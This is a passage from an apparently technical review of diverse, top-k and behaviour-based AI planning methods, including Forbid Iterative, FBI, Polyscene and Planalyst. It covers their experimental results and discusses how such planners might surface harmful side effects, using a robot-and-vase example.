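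Pooling can also discard plans that aren't reorderings of anything the planner has found. Suppose the planner finds P4 first, which is possible because it doesn't guarantee short plans. The pool then contains the action of storing the vase and the three steps of the walk through D and E. P3 uses only those three steps, so the algorithm rules it out, even though it is the only plan that leaves the vase where it was.

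The algorithm can't lose P1 in this way, because no other plan contains the action of entering the hall and hitting the vase. A harmful plan can be lost this way only when all its actions also occur in other plans, so the danger is greatest when the harm comes from a combination of steps. For example, suppose a robot has to clean a bath and a sink in the same room, and can use either bleach or an ammonia cleaner on each. Using both produces poisonous gas. If the planner first finds the plan that uses only bleach and then the plan that uses only ammonia, the pool contains all four actions, and the algorithm discards both poisonous plans unseen. The stability measure wouldn't favour them either, because the two safe plans are at distance 1 from each other, and so are the two poisonous ones.

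Katz and Sohrabi acknowledge that pooling may forbid such extra plans. But pooling keeps the rewritten task simple, because each round needs to forbid only one collection of actions, however many plans the program has found.

To make the final choice, the program sorts the plans by cost and looks for the most different pair, starting with the lowest-cost plans. It then repeatedly adds whichever plan makes the set most diverse. If it had collected all four plans in the vase task and had to choose two, it would probably choose P1 and P3 instead of P2 and P3. This would expose the harm only because the harmful plan also has the lowest cost.

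### Results on 1,276 tasks

Katz and Sohrabi tested the planner on 1,276 IPC tasks from 40 domains in which every action has the same cost. They allowed 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory per task and stopped after collecting 1,000 plans. A planner that found fewer than $k$ different plans got no credit for the task. The table compares Forbid Iterative with the competing planner that solved the most tasks. Each average distance is a planner's total stability score divided by the number of tasks it solved.

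| Plans requested | Tasks solved by Forbid Iterative | Tasks solved by best rival | Average distance, Forbid Iterative | Average distance, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,143 | 615 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1,113 | 430 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 909 | 78 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 552 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The rival in the first three rows is a planner by Roberts and colleagues that keeps separate queues for cost and diversity during its search. The rival in the last row is another of their planners, which takes actions at random. The average distances cover different tasks for each planner, so we can't use them to judge which would produce the more varied list for the same task. A planner based on landmark distance averaged 0.69 for five plans, slightly more than Forbid Iterative, but it solved only 178 tasks.

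Most of the advantage therefore comes from finding enough plans. Many earlier diverse planners change the search guidance to avoid plans they have already found. Katz and Sohrabi point out that the modified search can still return the same plans and waste time discarding them. Forbid Iterative changes the task and leaves the planner alone, so developers can substitute a better planner. The reported experiments used MERWIN, a planner designed to find plans quickly, but the older planner LAMA gave similar results.

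Forbid Iterative's average distance drops at least partly because the program can choose from as many as 1,000 plans when a user asks for five, but has to return everything it has collected when they ask for 1,000. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a list short enough to read.

The plans also had fairly low costs. Katz and Sohrabi compared the cost of each planner's lowest-cost plan with that of the lowest-cost plan any planner had found, then did the same for the second-lowest, and so on. A score of 1 means that no planner found plans with lower costs. For five plans, Forbid Iterative averaged 0.96, and the rival with the highest coverage averaged 0.87. Low cost matters if the list is meant to show what an agent might do. The score only compares plans that these planners found, so it doesn't show how close they are to the lowest possible cost.

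### Requiring a minimum distance

The average distance between five plans can be high even if two of them are almost identical, as long as the others are very different. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask for $k$ plans in which every pair is at least a distance $d$ apart. Their planner, LPG-d, builds a plan by repeatedly adding or removing actions to fix its flaws, and penalises changes that bring it closer to a reference plan. The reference is whichever plan already has the most others at distance $d$ or more. After finding a plan, LPG-d takes one from that group, deletes some of its actions at random and starts repairing again.

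On the largest problem in a satellite benchmark, LPG-d solved 242 of 266 combinations of $k$ and $d$, taking 5.5 seconds on average. On a large delivery problem, it solved 161 combinations and took about 152 seconds on average, with a limit of 300 seconds. LPG-d can also fail when a suitable set of plans exists, because it never removes a plan it has already accepted.

Katz and Sohrabi adapted Forbid Iterative to the same problem. They collected up to 2,000 plans, treated each as a point in a network, and drew a line between any two that were at least $d$ apart. A suitable set of plans is then a clique, a group of points that are all joined to each other. Finding cliques can be very slow in principle, but a standard optimisation program rarely needed more than 10 seconds. Each pair of figures in the table gives the number of tasks solved by Forbid Iterative, then the number solved by LPG-d.

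| Plans requested | $d = 0.15$ | $d = 0.25$ | $d = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,011, 675 | 974, 671 | 890, 652 |
| 10 | 946, 632 | 912, 623 | 771, 586 |
| 100 | 569, 532 | 454, 517 | 213, 433 |
| 1,000 | 152, 396 | 80, 359 | 3, 234 |

Forbid Iterative is clearly better for 5 or 10 plans, and LPG-d is better for 1,000. Forbid Iterative has only 2,000 plans to choose from, so it will seldom find 1,000 that are all far apart. LPG-d looks for distant plans throughout the search, and is already better at 100 plans for the two larger distances.

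Roberts and colleagues tested a version of LPG-d called LPG-diffmax and found that some of its variety comes from padding plans with unnecessary actions. Nguyen and colleagues had already noticed a related problem, that most of the difference between two plans could come from one being much longer. They added an optional rule that each plan must contribute a minimum share of the difference. This rule would not catch the two robots switching on different lamps, because each contributes five unnecessary actions.

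### How varied could a list be?

A planner that meets a minimum distance may still return a less varied set than the task allows. When Katz and Sohrabi published their taxonomy of diverse planning in 2020, they knew of no planner that guaranteed the most diverse set. It was unclear how a planner could guarantee this without generating every plan, and many tasks have infinitely many plans. A search ordered by cost can stop once every remaining plan has too high a cost, but a search for diverse plans has no similar point at which every remaining plan must be too similar to the ones already found.

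Limiting plan cost makes the problem manageable. In *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning* (2022), Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea first use a top-quality planner to collect every plan within the limit, leaving out plans that only reorder the actions of one already collected. They then choose the most varied set of $k$ plans. They also limit how often a plan may return to the same state, because zero-cost actions could otherwise produce infinitely many plans.

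Choosing diverse plans is hard even from a complete list. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a list contains $k$ plans that are all at least $d$ apart is NP-complete. Their proof turns any network into a list of plans, one per point, so that two plans are at least $d$ apart exactly when a line joins their points. Choosing $k$ such plans then amounts to finding a clique, a set of $k$ points that are all joined to each other. Researchers believe no fast method for finding cliques exists, which would rule out a fast method for choosing plans.

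The simple method of adding one plan at a time does well in practice. Katz and colleagues asked for five plans and tried to make the smallest distance between any two as large as possible. They tested on 1,797 IPC tasks and collected candidate plans with several planners. With SymK, the simple method produced a set for 702 tasks when only minimum-cost plans were allowed, and for 624 when plans could cost up to 120% of the minimum. The exact method did so for 379 and 196, because it needs every plan within the limit before it can start choosing. On tasks where both methods worked and there was a choice to make, the simple method found an equally varied set in 106 of 176 cases at the lower limit and 63 of 129 at the higher one. Most of its other sets were within 0.1 of the best score. The simple method always chose in under 1.2 seconds, while the exact method sometimes took almost half an hour.

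When the goal is to find side effects, a guarantee that the plans are as varied as possible may not be worth the time it takes to compute. In the vase task, an exact method could return P2 and P3 and prove that no pair is more varied.

The collecting stage is more useful here. If it finishes, it has found at least one ordering of every set of actions that can reach the goal within the cost limit, including P1. The program drops the plan that breaks the vase only when it chooses which plans to show. A different measure at that stage, such as one that compares outcomes as behaviour planning does, could keep it.

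### What a reader would notice

In their experiments, Katz and Sohrabi count solved tasks and compare costs and distances, but they don't ask people to read the lists. Abdelwahed and colleagues appeal to human judgment, but in their case studies they decide themselves which plans a person would consider similar. Roberts and colleagues suggest that users may care less about a diversity score than about seeing the trade-offs that matter in their domain, and call for measures that reflect the user's point of view.

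Researchers could also use the DESPITE robot tasks in a test with people, giving one group the five lowest-cost plans for each task and another group five plans chosen for their distance from one another. They could then count how many people in each group noticed the hidden danger and how many picked a safe plan.

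## Behaviour planning and Polyscene: one plan for each kind of outcome

The usual measures of plan distance ignore harm, so switching on a few lamps can count as a bigger difference than breaking a vase. Behaviour planning replaces distance with features that an analyst chooses to distinguish plans, and the planner looks for one plan for each combination of the features' values. *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Polyscene, a 2026 program, applies the same idea to world events and produces one story for each outcome that a short chain of events could cause.

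### Forbidding a whole group of plans

Each feature has a list of possible values and a rule for reading the value from a plan. For a team of planetary rovers, one feature might be the number of rovers a plan uses, and another might be the order in which the rovers collect samples. The features form a grid with one cell for every combination of values. Abdelwahed and colleagues call each cell a *behaviour*, and they measure the variety of a set of plans by counting the cells its plans fall into.

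This count and the distance measures can rank sets of plans differently. In one example with two sets of three rover plans, the first set scores higher for differences between actions (0.81 against 0.55) but covers only two cells, while the second covers three.

The planner is called Forbid Behaviour Iterative, or FBI, and it runs a loop:

1. It finds a plan and works out which cell the plan is in.
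2. It forbids every plan in that cell and searches again.
3. It stops when it has enough plans or can't find one in a new cell.

If the user wants more plans than there are cells, FBI goes back to forbidding plans individually.

Suppose the only feature in the vase task is the final state of the vase, and plans may have up to four steps. If FBI first finds P1, which crosses the hall and breaks the vase, it forbids every plan that leaves the vase broken. It might next find P3, the walk through D and E, and forbid every plan that leaves the vase standing. The two remaining plans both leave the vase in storage, so FBI returns only one of them, either P2, which crosses the hall after storing the vase, or P4, which walks round unnecessarily. A fourth search finds nothing. The order may vary, but FBI always returns one plan for each of the vase's three possible final states.

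Adding ten lamps to the building doesn't lengthen this list, because plans that differ only in the order they switch on the lamps before crossing the hall are in the same cell. The method can also separate plans that a list ignoring order would merge. For example, if one feature is whether the kitchen floor is clean at the end, mopping before taking out the leaky rubbish bag is in a different cell from mopping afterwards.

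Users can also see from the cells why two plans differ. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that a distance is only a number and doesn't give the reason. With the vase feature, each plan has a label such as "vase broken", which could alert someone who would have missed the danger in a list of actions.

### Turning the features into logic

FBI translates the planning task into a logical formula. The formula has a separate copy of every fluent for each step, and a variable for each action at each step that is true if the agent takes that action then. For plans with $n$ steps, it has the form

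$$\text{Start}(s_0) \wedge \text{Step}(s_0, s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{Step}(s_{n-1}, s_n) \wedge \text{Goal}(s_n),$$

where $s_i$ is the state after step $i$. "Start" requires $s_0$ to be the initial state, each "Step" requires a state to follow from the one before it by the rules of the model, and "Goal" requires the goal to hold at the end. Any set of values that makes the whole formula true describes a plan.

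FBI then adds formulas that define the features, along with $\neg b$ ("not $b$") for each behaviour $b$ already found. After finding P1, it adds the requirement that "broken" be false at the last step. A general-purpose program called Z3 looks for values that satisfy the formula.

If Z3 proves that no such values exist, no plan within the length limit has a new behaviour. The analyst then knows that the list covers every combination of the chosen features that is possible within that limit, which a sample of plans chosen by distance can't guarantee. If Z3 runs out of time, the analyst doesn't learn whether the missing combinations are possible.

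### More kinds of plan, but fewer solved tasks

Abdelwahed and colleagues compared FBI with Forbid Iterative and the top-k planner SymK on 1,450 tasks from 41 domains, with 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory per task. In the table below, Forbid Iterative collects its usual pool of plans and then picks those that cover the most cells. The averages include only tasks that both FBI and Forbid Iterative solved.

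| Length limit | Plans requested | Tasks solved by FBI | Tasks solved by Forbid Iterative | Tasks solved by SymK | Average cells, FBI | Average cells, Forbid Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest plans only | 5 | 213 | 559 | 746 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Shortest plans only | 100 | 156 | 244 | 479 | 62.1 | 40.5 |
| Shortest plans only | 1,000 | 114 | 67 | 243 | 820.6 | 177.5 |
| Twice the shortest | 5 | 65 | 603 | 758 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
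| Twice the shortest | 100 | 60 | 350 | 575 | 51.5 | 28.0 |
| Twice the shortest | 1,000 | 58 | 95 | 375 | 335.1 | 209.8 |

FBI covered more cells in every row but usually solved far fewer tasks. Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute the fewer solved tasks to a simple encoding that allows one action per step and grows with the number of ground actions. They didn't compare FBI's cells directly with SymK's. On 393 tasks that both SymK and Forbid Iterative solved, five of SymK's shortest plans covered about 2.5 cells on average, while the first five from Forbid Iterative covered 3.3.

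For a short list, it may be enough to collect plans first and then choose among them by behaviour. When plans could be up to twice the shortest length, Forbid Iterative covered 4.2 cells with five plans, not far below FBI's 4.9, and solved about nine times as many tasks. However, this approach misses a rare outcome if no plan in the pool leads to it.

These counts don't measure how well either planner finds side effects, because the experiments used other features: plan length, the number of resources used and the order in which the plan achieves its goals. P2 and P3 each have three steps, one robot and one goal, so with those features they are in the same cell. FBI would return only one of them, and the reader might never see the plan that leaves the vase in place.

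### Somebody still has to think of the vase

An analyst who makes the vase a feature must already realise that it might matter, so the method won't help someone who has forgotten the vase. But the analyst doesn't need to know that the robot can break it, or how, so making it a feature takes less foresight than forbidding the damage.

Making every fluent outside the goal a feature would remove the need to choose features, but $n$ such fluents produce $2^n$ cells. The vase task has seven, so it has 128 cells. Only three contain plans, so FBI would need four searches. Adding ten lamps that the robot can switch on from anywhere gives $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ cells, and 3,072 of them contain plans, because each of the three outcomes for the vase can occur with any of the 1,024 combinations of lamps. In a list with one plan from each of these cells, a third of the plans would break the vase, but few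 people would read 3,072 plans that differ mainly in which lamps are on.

A compromise that takes less computation would be to search once for each fluent, for a plan that leaves that fluent different from its initial value. This would take 17 searches in the building with lamps, and one of them would have to return a plan with a broken vase. It would not reliably find harm that arises only from a combination, such as using bleach on the bath and ammonia on the sink, unless the model had a fluent for the gas. Abdelwahed and colleagues don't report trying this.

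### Planning with a simulator

A symbolic model contains only the effects that a person or a learning program has put into it. A simulator calculates the next state from the current state and an action, and can produce consequences that would be difficult to write as separate rules. This could make it better for finding side effects, but the methods described so far can't use a simulator because they need to inspect each action's preconditions and effects.

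Benke, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators*, use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many sequences of actions and records how well each turns out. The results form a tree in which each branch is a possible next action. A second program then extracts plans from the tree without running the simulator again. If $Q$ is the estimated value of an action, the program scores a plan by

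$$\prod_i \frac{Q(\text{action chosen at step } i)}{Q(\text{best action available at step } i)}.$$

The best plan therefore scores 1. A plan scores 0.75 if it once takes an action worth 0.6 when the best available action was worth 0.8, and is otherwise optimal. The program extracts plans in order of this score and can skip any that are too similar to those it has already extracted.

In the main experiment, a planner had to deliver medical supplies with up to five drones. Enemies on the map would shoot down any drone that passed nearby, but the planner's model left them out. The researchers flew the planned routes in a simulation that included the enemies, and counted a set of routes as successful if at least one drone arrived. They compared a single best route with several kinds of route set across 2,000 problems with different numbers of enemies. In one kind of set, at least half the locations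 on each route had to differ from those on any other. At medium to high danger, this varied set succeeded 1.8 to 3.7 times as often as the single route. It also did significantly better than the highest-scoring routes chosen without regard to variety.

This comes close to testing the claim in Klassen and colleagues' position paper that varied plans can help when a model leaves something out. The drone planner had no information about the enemies, yet its varied lists of plans were more likely to contain a safe route. The setting favoured this result, though, because the danger depended on location and the planner also compared plans by location. All the drones could be sent out, so nobody had to identify the safe route in advance. With one robot and one vase, someone would have to pick the right plan before the robot moved.

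Building the tree took about 1.5 seconds, and extracting the varied set from it took less than 2 milliseconds, so a user could try several definitions of variety on the same tree. But Benke and colleagues warn that plans with very different states and actions may still be effectively the same.

### Features that cover the whole course of a plan

To address that problem, *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) adapts FBI to simulators. Linear temporal logic is a language for describing sequences of states, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The planner searches through the states that the simulator produces and abandons any path whose behaviour matches one it has already found. To limit the search, it also discards states that don't make a new combination of facts true. It can therefore miss behaviours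 that exist, so a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof from Z3.

Temporal features could reveal harm that is not visible in the final state. For example, an analyst could separate plans in which a truck never blocks a path from plans in which it blocks the path temporarily. The scores in the wildlife experiments did not reflect this difference.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested 1,358 problems. Most were standard planning tasks presented to the planner as simulators, 50 were levels of the puzzle game Puzznic, and 18 were simulated network attacks. In Puzznic, blocks fall under gravity and can set off chains of matches, which are hard to describe in a symbolic model. The features were the order in which the planner achieved its goals and, for all but the network attacks, the cost of the plan or the final game score. They compared the planner with a simpler version that forbids only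 the exact plans it has already found.

| Plans requested | Problems solved by full version | Problems solved by simple version | Average behaviours, full version | Average behaviours, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 193 | 222 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 108 | 201 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 78 | 179 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

On the problems that both versions solved, finding ten plans took the full version 8.2 minutes on average and the simple version 0.4 minutes. The search itself is also weak, since the simple version solved only 434 of the 1,358 problems even when it had to find just one plan.

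In the network problems, the feature was the order in which an attacker takes over computers. On the eight problems that both versions solved for five plans, the full version found 13 behaviours in total and the simple version found 8. In the first problem, which has three connected computers, the full version found two orders of attack. Finding these orders automates part of what the analysts did by hand in the 2005 insider study. However, orders of attack aren't the same as weaknesses, and one countermeasure might block several orders.

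### Stories, a town and a Goomba

*From Stories to Cities to Games* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2026) gives three demonstrations of behaviour planning. In the first, the planner writes plots about Aladdin, Jasmine, a genie, a villain and a dragon. The goal is for any two characters to marry, and the feature is who is married at the end. Like the state of the vase, it depends only on the final state. In one of the three published plots, the dragon falls in love with Aladdin and gives him the magic lamp, which he uses to put a love spell on Jasmine.

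The second demonstration plans changes to land use in the Scottish town of St Andrews and sorts the plans by two scores, one for sustainability and one for the mix of land types. It has no goal state, only a limit of ten actions. The conversion rules are deliberately simple, and Abdelwahed and colleagues say a realistic version would need rules from an urban planner.

The third is the closest published match to the vase example. The planner has to get Super Mario to the right-hand edge of the screen, and the feature is whether he kills an enemy on the way. The planner returns one plan in which he kills an enemy called a Goomba and one in which he avoids it. The goal doesn't mention the Goomba, so its death is a side effect, and the list includes both the harmful plan and an alternative.

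The demonstration also shows how much work it can take to add a feature. The researchers wanted to consider features such as the score and number of coins, but they couldn't easily read them from the game's memory. The planner's usual search also performed poorly, so they replaced it with one designed for Super Mario. The paper doesn't report a test with authors, town planners or game designers. It suggests that programs might learn features from data or from users' reactions, which could one day reduce the need to think of the vase in advance.

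### IBM's scenario system: group the plans afterwards

Risk analysts, like people checking a robot's plans, want to know what could happen, including things nobody has listed, but can read only a few possibilities. In scenario planning, a group of experts writes several stories about the future, and an organisation prepares for each. Feblowitz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues write in *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* that the manual process involves dozens of experts and hundreds to thousands of person-hours.

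IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor automates much of this work. *An AI Planning Solution to Scenario Generation for Enterprise Risk Management* (Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it, and *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Sohrabi, Katz and colleagues, 2019) describes it at greater length. Experts draw diagrams of causes and effects, which requires no knowledge of planning. One diagram might show what makes a currency fall against the dollar and how the effects of that fall eventually reach the company. The system then generates questions, which the experts answer by rating the likelihood and impact of each link, and the importance of each main event, as low, medium or high.

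A translator turns every link into an action. Links that the experts rate as likely and serious get a low cost, so the lowest-cost plans are the chains that matter most by those ratings. Another part of the system collects news, and the user selects current developments from it. Each plan has to account for these developments or discard them as irrelevant. The system generates many low-cost plans and turns each group of similar plans into a scenario. Plans may count as similar, for instance, if they end with the same facts true.

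The diagrams connect to one another, so the planner can find chains that don't appear in any single diagram. In one example, high inflation weakens a currency, the weak currency gives an exporting country an advantage, a commodity becomes cheaper, local businesses make less profit, and clients invest less in IBM's products. The first part of this chain comes from a diagram about currencies and the rest from one about commodity prices, and someone who had read both might still have missed the connection.

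According to IBM Research, the system avoids traditional statistical forecasting because important events may never have happened before, which leaves little data to learn from. Sohrabi and colleagues collected feedback from a pilot deployment within IBM. The scenarios were meant to start conversations between analysts and decision makers, and feedback is a reasonable way to judge whether they did. But feedback can't measure how often the scenarios included a surprise that later occurred. That would require comparing old scenarios with later events.

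Grouping plans after the search has the same weakness as a top-k list. An outcome can form a scenario only if at least one plan leading to it ranks high enough to be in the original collection. If the first 1,000 plans all break the vase, as they can in the task with ten lamps, no grouping will produce a scenario in which it stays intact. The ranking also favours likely chains, although the system is supposed to help people imagine unlikely futures with serious effects.

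### Polyscene: a budget instead of a goal

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) fixes the groups before the search instead of after it. The analyst chooses some fluents as *drivers*, such as whether two countries are at war, and each combination of their final values is an outcome. There is no goal state. The analyst also sets the maximum number of events in a story, and Polyscene returns one story for every outcome that an acceptable story can reach within that limit. It doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood.

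Without a goal, almost any sequence of events would count as a story, so Polyscene applies several rules:

- An action must serve whoever takes it, by improving something they want, answering an action aimed at them, or starting a chain of events that does one of these.
- Each action after the first must connect to something earlier in the story, and an accident or other event that nobody chooses must lead to somebody's later action.
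- Nobody may act from a state that the story has already passed through.
- The story can't contain facts that contradict each other.
- Something the organisation cares about must end up different, and the outcome must not be the one it already expects.

The paper illustrates the rules with a simplified version of an exercise that the oil company Shell ran in 1972, the year before the Arab oil embargo. The drivers are whether a cartel of oil producers is united and whether the region is at war. The model allows 14 sequences of up to three events, counting the empty one, and only two satisfy the rules. In one, war breaks out, an oil-importing country resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. A divided cartel in a region at war is also possible, but it takes four events.

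Polyscene uses a logic solver called clingo, which can return one solution for each combination of driver values in a single run. FBI would find the same outcomes but would have to start a new search for each one.

The rule that actions must serve a purpose would also help with the vase. Suppose the robot's only aim is to be in C. In P4, it stores the vase and then walks round through D and E, so storing the vase achieves nothing, and Polyscene would reject the plan. It would accept P2, because storing the vase lets the robot enter the cleared hall. It would also reject every plan in which the robot switches on a lamp for no reason. An analyst could then use all 17 fluents outside the goal as drivers, and the number of outcomes would fall from 3,072 to three. This follows from the paper's definitions if the analyst leaves out the optional rules about what the organisation cares about and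 expects. The researchers don't report trying it on a robot task.

The same rule, that every action has a purpose, could lead a planner to discard plans in which a careless robot causes real harm, such as by needlessly reheating food in DESPITE.

### Eight stories about war

Polyscene's first case study starts on 1 January 2021 and covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The drivers are whether each of the 15 pairs of countries is at war, which gives $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible outcomes. The model has 65 types of action, based on a standard classification of political events in the news. A program sets the initial relations from one week of news reports and from tables that the researchers maintain by hand.

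With a budget of five events, Polyscene found eight outcomes in 8.4 seconds. Abdelwahed and colleagues then checked which of the wars had taken place by 1 January 2026, counting a pair as at war if each side had struck the other's forces or territory.

| Pairs at war in the story | Pairs that later fought |
|---|---|
| Iran and Israel | Iran and Israel |
| Iran and US | Iran and US |
| Russia and Ukraine | Russia and Ukraine |
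| Iran and Israel, Iran and US | both |
| Iran and Ukraine, Iran and US | Iran and US only |
| Iran and US, Russia and US | Iran and US only |
| Iran and Ukraine | neither side |
| Russia and US | neither side |

Three of the 15 pairs fought during those five years, and each of those wars appears in at least one story. The stories also contain two wars that didn't happen, and four of the eight stories include at least one of them. This is a good result for a list that someone could read in a few minutes.

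It looks weaker if we compare whole outcomes. An outcome specifies which pairs are at peace as well as which are at war. Russia and Ukraine were at war from February 2022 until the end of the period, so no outcome without that war occurred, including the one in which only Iran and Israel are fighting. Of the eight outcomes, only the one with Russia and Ukraine at war and every other pair at peace matches the actual situation at some point in the five years. In June 2025, all three wars were under way at once, but no story with five events includes all three together. A budget of seven events raises the number of outcomes to 11. One of the added outcomes has Russia at war with Ukraine and Iran at war with the United States, but Iran and Israel at peace.

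A story can also end in a war that did happen but get the events leading up to it wrong. In the story about Ukraine, Russia makes demands, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia, and Russia then masses forces and attacks. Russia did mass forces before it invaded, but the appeal to Iran is an odd step. In the story about Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, whereas in June 2025 the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites and Iran retaliated. Polyscene keeps the first acceptable story the solver finds for each outcome. That story can show that the outcome is possible, but blocking its chain of events might not prevent the outcome.

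### Closed canals and a missed factory stoppage

The second case study is about how disruption to a shipping route could affect a manufacturer or refiner that depends on it. It covers the Suez and Panama canals, the Strait of Hormuz and the port of Baltimore, again from 1 January 2021 and with five events. The drivers are whether the route is closed, whether shipping lines have diverted, and whether the company has stopped a production line. Each run took 0.07 seconds.

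For each of the four routes, Polyscene returned the same three outcomes: the route closed, the lines diverted, or both. Of these 12 outcomes, Abdelwahed and colleagues count three as having happened. Container lines avoided the Red Sea from December 2023, a collapsed bridge closed the port of Baltimore in March 2024 and sent ships elsewhere, and drought led one shipping company to divert some cargo from the Panama Canal. Eight didn't happen, including all three for Hormuz. The researchers exclude the remaining one, in which the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, because they had used it to set a threshold in the model.

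The plans missed the last step in the chain, the factory stoppages. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted work at European plants because parts or materials were late. In the model, a company stops a line only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, so a stoppage takes more than five events. The researchers say that a larger budget could reach it, but their results with seven events still show only three outcomes for Suez. A limit on length can therefore leave out the most serious consequence of an event even when the plans include the event itself. The same could happen with a robot if the damage comes several steps after the action that makes it likely.

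Other errors came from actions missing from the model. In the Panama story, a blockage leads to a detour through the Strait of Magellan. The real cause was low water, and the cargo crossed Panama by rail. The model had no railway, so the planner could not have produced that response with any budget.

### How much came from hindsight

The researchers took care to keep later information out of the starting states. To set the thresholds for interpreting news about countries, they used weeks in 2020 and eight pairs of countries whose relations were clear. They took the types of shipping event from literature published before 2021. They describe the comparison with later events as an illustration, not a standalone test.

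But the researchers built the models in 2026, when they knew what had happened. The six countries include every party to the three wars. The choice of shipping routes is even more suspicious. An analyst in January 2021 would have had good reason to worry about Suez, Panama and Hormuz, but it is hard to see why they would have added the port of Baltimore. The researchers also chose the actions, the countries' motives and the entries in the hand-made tables, which show, for example, which states want to change the existing order and whom each state can strike. Knowledge of later wars could have unintentionally influenced any of these choices.

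The starting relations also explain much of this result. Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three that later fought about 2% of the time. But Polyscene's starting state already described seven pairs as hostile or tense, including the three that later fought, and picking five of those seven at random would include all three about 29% of the time. The planner removed two of the seven, Russia–Israel and China–United States, and neither pair fought. This is only weak evidence that the search added something to what an informed reader of the news would have guessed.

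For a stronger test, the researchers could choose countries and routes by a fixed rule, such as the largest military budgets or the busiest ports, and run the same model from many past dates. The program that builds the starting state already accepts other dates and countries, but the researchers would have to extend the tables using only information available at each date. They could also publish the stories for a date in 2026 and later compare them with what happened.

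## Planalyst: counting and querying plans without listing them

Behaviour planners and Polyscene reduce the reading by returning one plan for each kind of outcome. But someone who only wants to know whether any plan breaks the vase doesn't need to read plans at all. David Speck, a developer of the top-k planner SymK, and four colleagues built Planalyst to answer such questions. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) describes how it turns all the plans up to a chosen length into one logical formula. Planalyst can then count the plans, or work out what share of them have a given property, without listing any.

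### Counting without listing

The formula resembles the one that the behaviour planner FBI uses, with a variable for every fluent and every action at every step. If several solutions describe the same plan, a planner can still find a single plan, but a count of the solutions would be too high. The two actions of P1, which crosses the hall and breaks the vase, could occupy any two steps of a four-step formula, which would give six solutions for one plan. Planalyst therefore adds a rule that once a step has no action, no later step has one. Each plan then matches exactly one solution.

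Counting the solutions of an ordinary formula is slow, so another program first compiles the formula into a form called d-DNNF, short for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. It consists of "and"s and "or"s, with "not" only directly in front of a variable, and it obeys two rules:

- The parts that an "and" joins share no variables. The number of solutions for the whole is therefore the product of the numbers for the parts.
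- Every "or" splits on one variable, which is true in one branch and false in the other. No solution belongs to both branches, so the program can add their numbers.

Suppose a formula describes ten independent lamps, each of which is on or off. Multiplying the number of states for each lamp gives 1,024 combinations, without the need to list them. The steps of a plan depend on one another, so the compiled formula needs more branches and can become too large for the computer's memory.

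Compiling the formula takes the most computation. After that, one pass through the compiled formula counts the plans. To count only the plans that break the vase, the program sets "not broken at the last step" to zero and repeats the pass.

### Four questions about an action

Let $\mathrm{Plans}_\ell$ be the set of all plans with at most $\ell$ steps, and $\mathrm{Plans}_\ell(a)$ those that use action $a$. Planalyst can answer these questions:

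1. Does some plan use $a$? If so, the paper calls $a$ a *brave* action.
2. Does every plan use $a$? If so, $a$ is *cautious*.
3. What share of the plans use $a$? This is $|\mathrm{Plans}_\ell(a)| / |\mathrm{Plans}_\ell|$.
4. Is $a$ still an open choice, which some plans include and others leave out? If so, $a$ is a *facet*.

The vase task has one plan with two steps, three with at most three and four with at most four. The shares change with the limit:

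| Action | $\ell = 2$ | $\ell = 3$ | $\ell = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter hall, hitting vase | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Leave hall | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Store vase | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Enter cleared hall | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Each step of the walk through D and E | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A share of 0 means no plan uses the action, and a share of 1 means every plan does. An action with a share in between is a facet. With a limit of two steps, the robot has no choices and must hit the vase. With three or four steps, all seven actions are facets, so the robot can avoid any one of them and still reach C.

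Queries can also combine actions with fluents. A plan satisfies a query about a fluent if the fluent is true at any point in the plan. This is useful for finding temporary harm, but it can mislead someone who asks whether the vase is standing, because all four plans start with the vase standing and so satisfy the query. To find the plans that leave it standing, the query has to specify the last step. Only P3, the walk through D and E, satisfies that query.

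Facets also show how much each choice settles. The paper defines the *significance* of an action as the fraction of facets that disappear when the plan has to include it:

$$\frac{|\text{facets before}| - |\text{facets after}|}{|\text{facets before}|}.$$

With a limit of four steps, hitting the vase has a significance of 1, because only P1 remains. Going from A to D has a significance of 6/7, because the only choice left is whether to store the vase first. Storing the vase has a significance of 2/7, because both routes stay open.

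The four questions differ in difficulty. The results below assume that the length limit grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

| Question | Complexity | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does some plan use the action? | NP-complete | One plan that uses it proves a "yes" |
| Does every plan use it? | coNP-complete | One plan without it proves a "no" |
| Is it a facet? | NP-complete | One plan with it and one without it prove a "yes" |
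| Is its share exactly $p$? | C₌P-complete | A comparison of two counts, either of which may be enormous |
| How many plans are there? | #P-complete | A count of every solution |

In theory, then, finding out whether some plan breaks the vase is no harder than finding out whether any plan reaches C. A solver that looks for one solution at a time can answer the question. Only questions about the number or share of plans need counting and a compiled formula.

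### More plans than anyone can read

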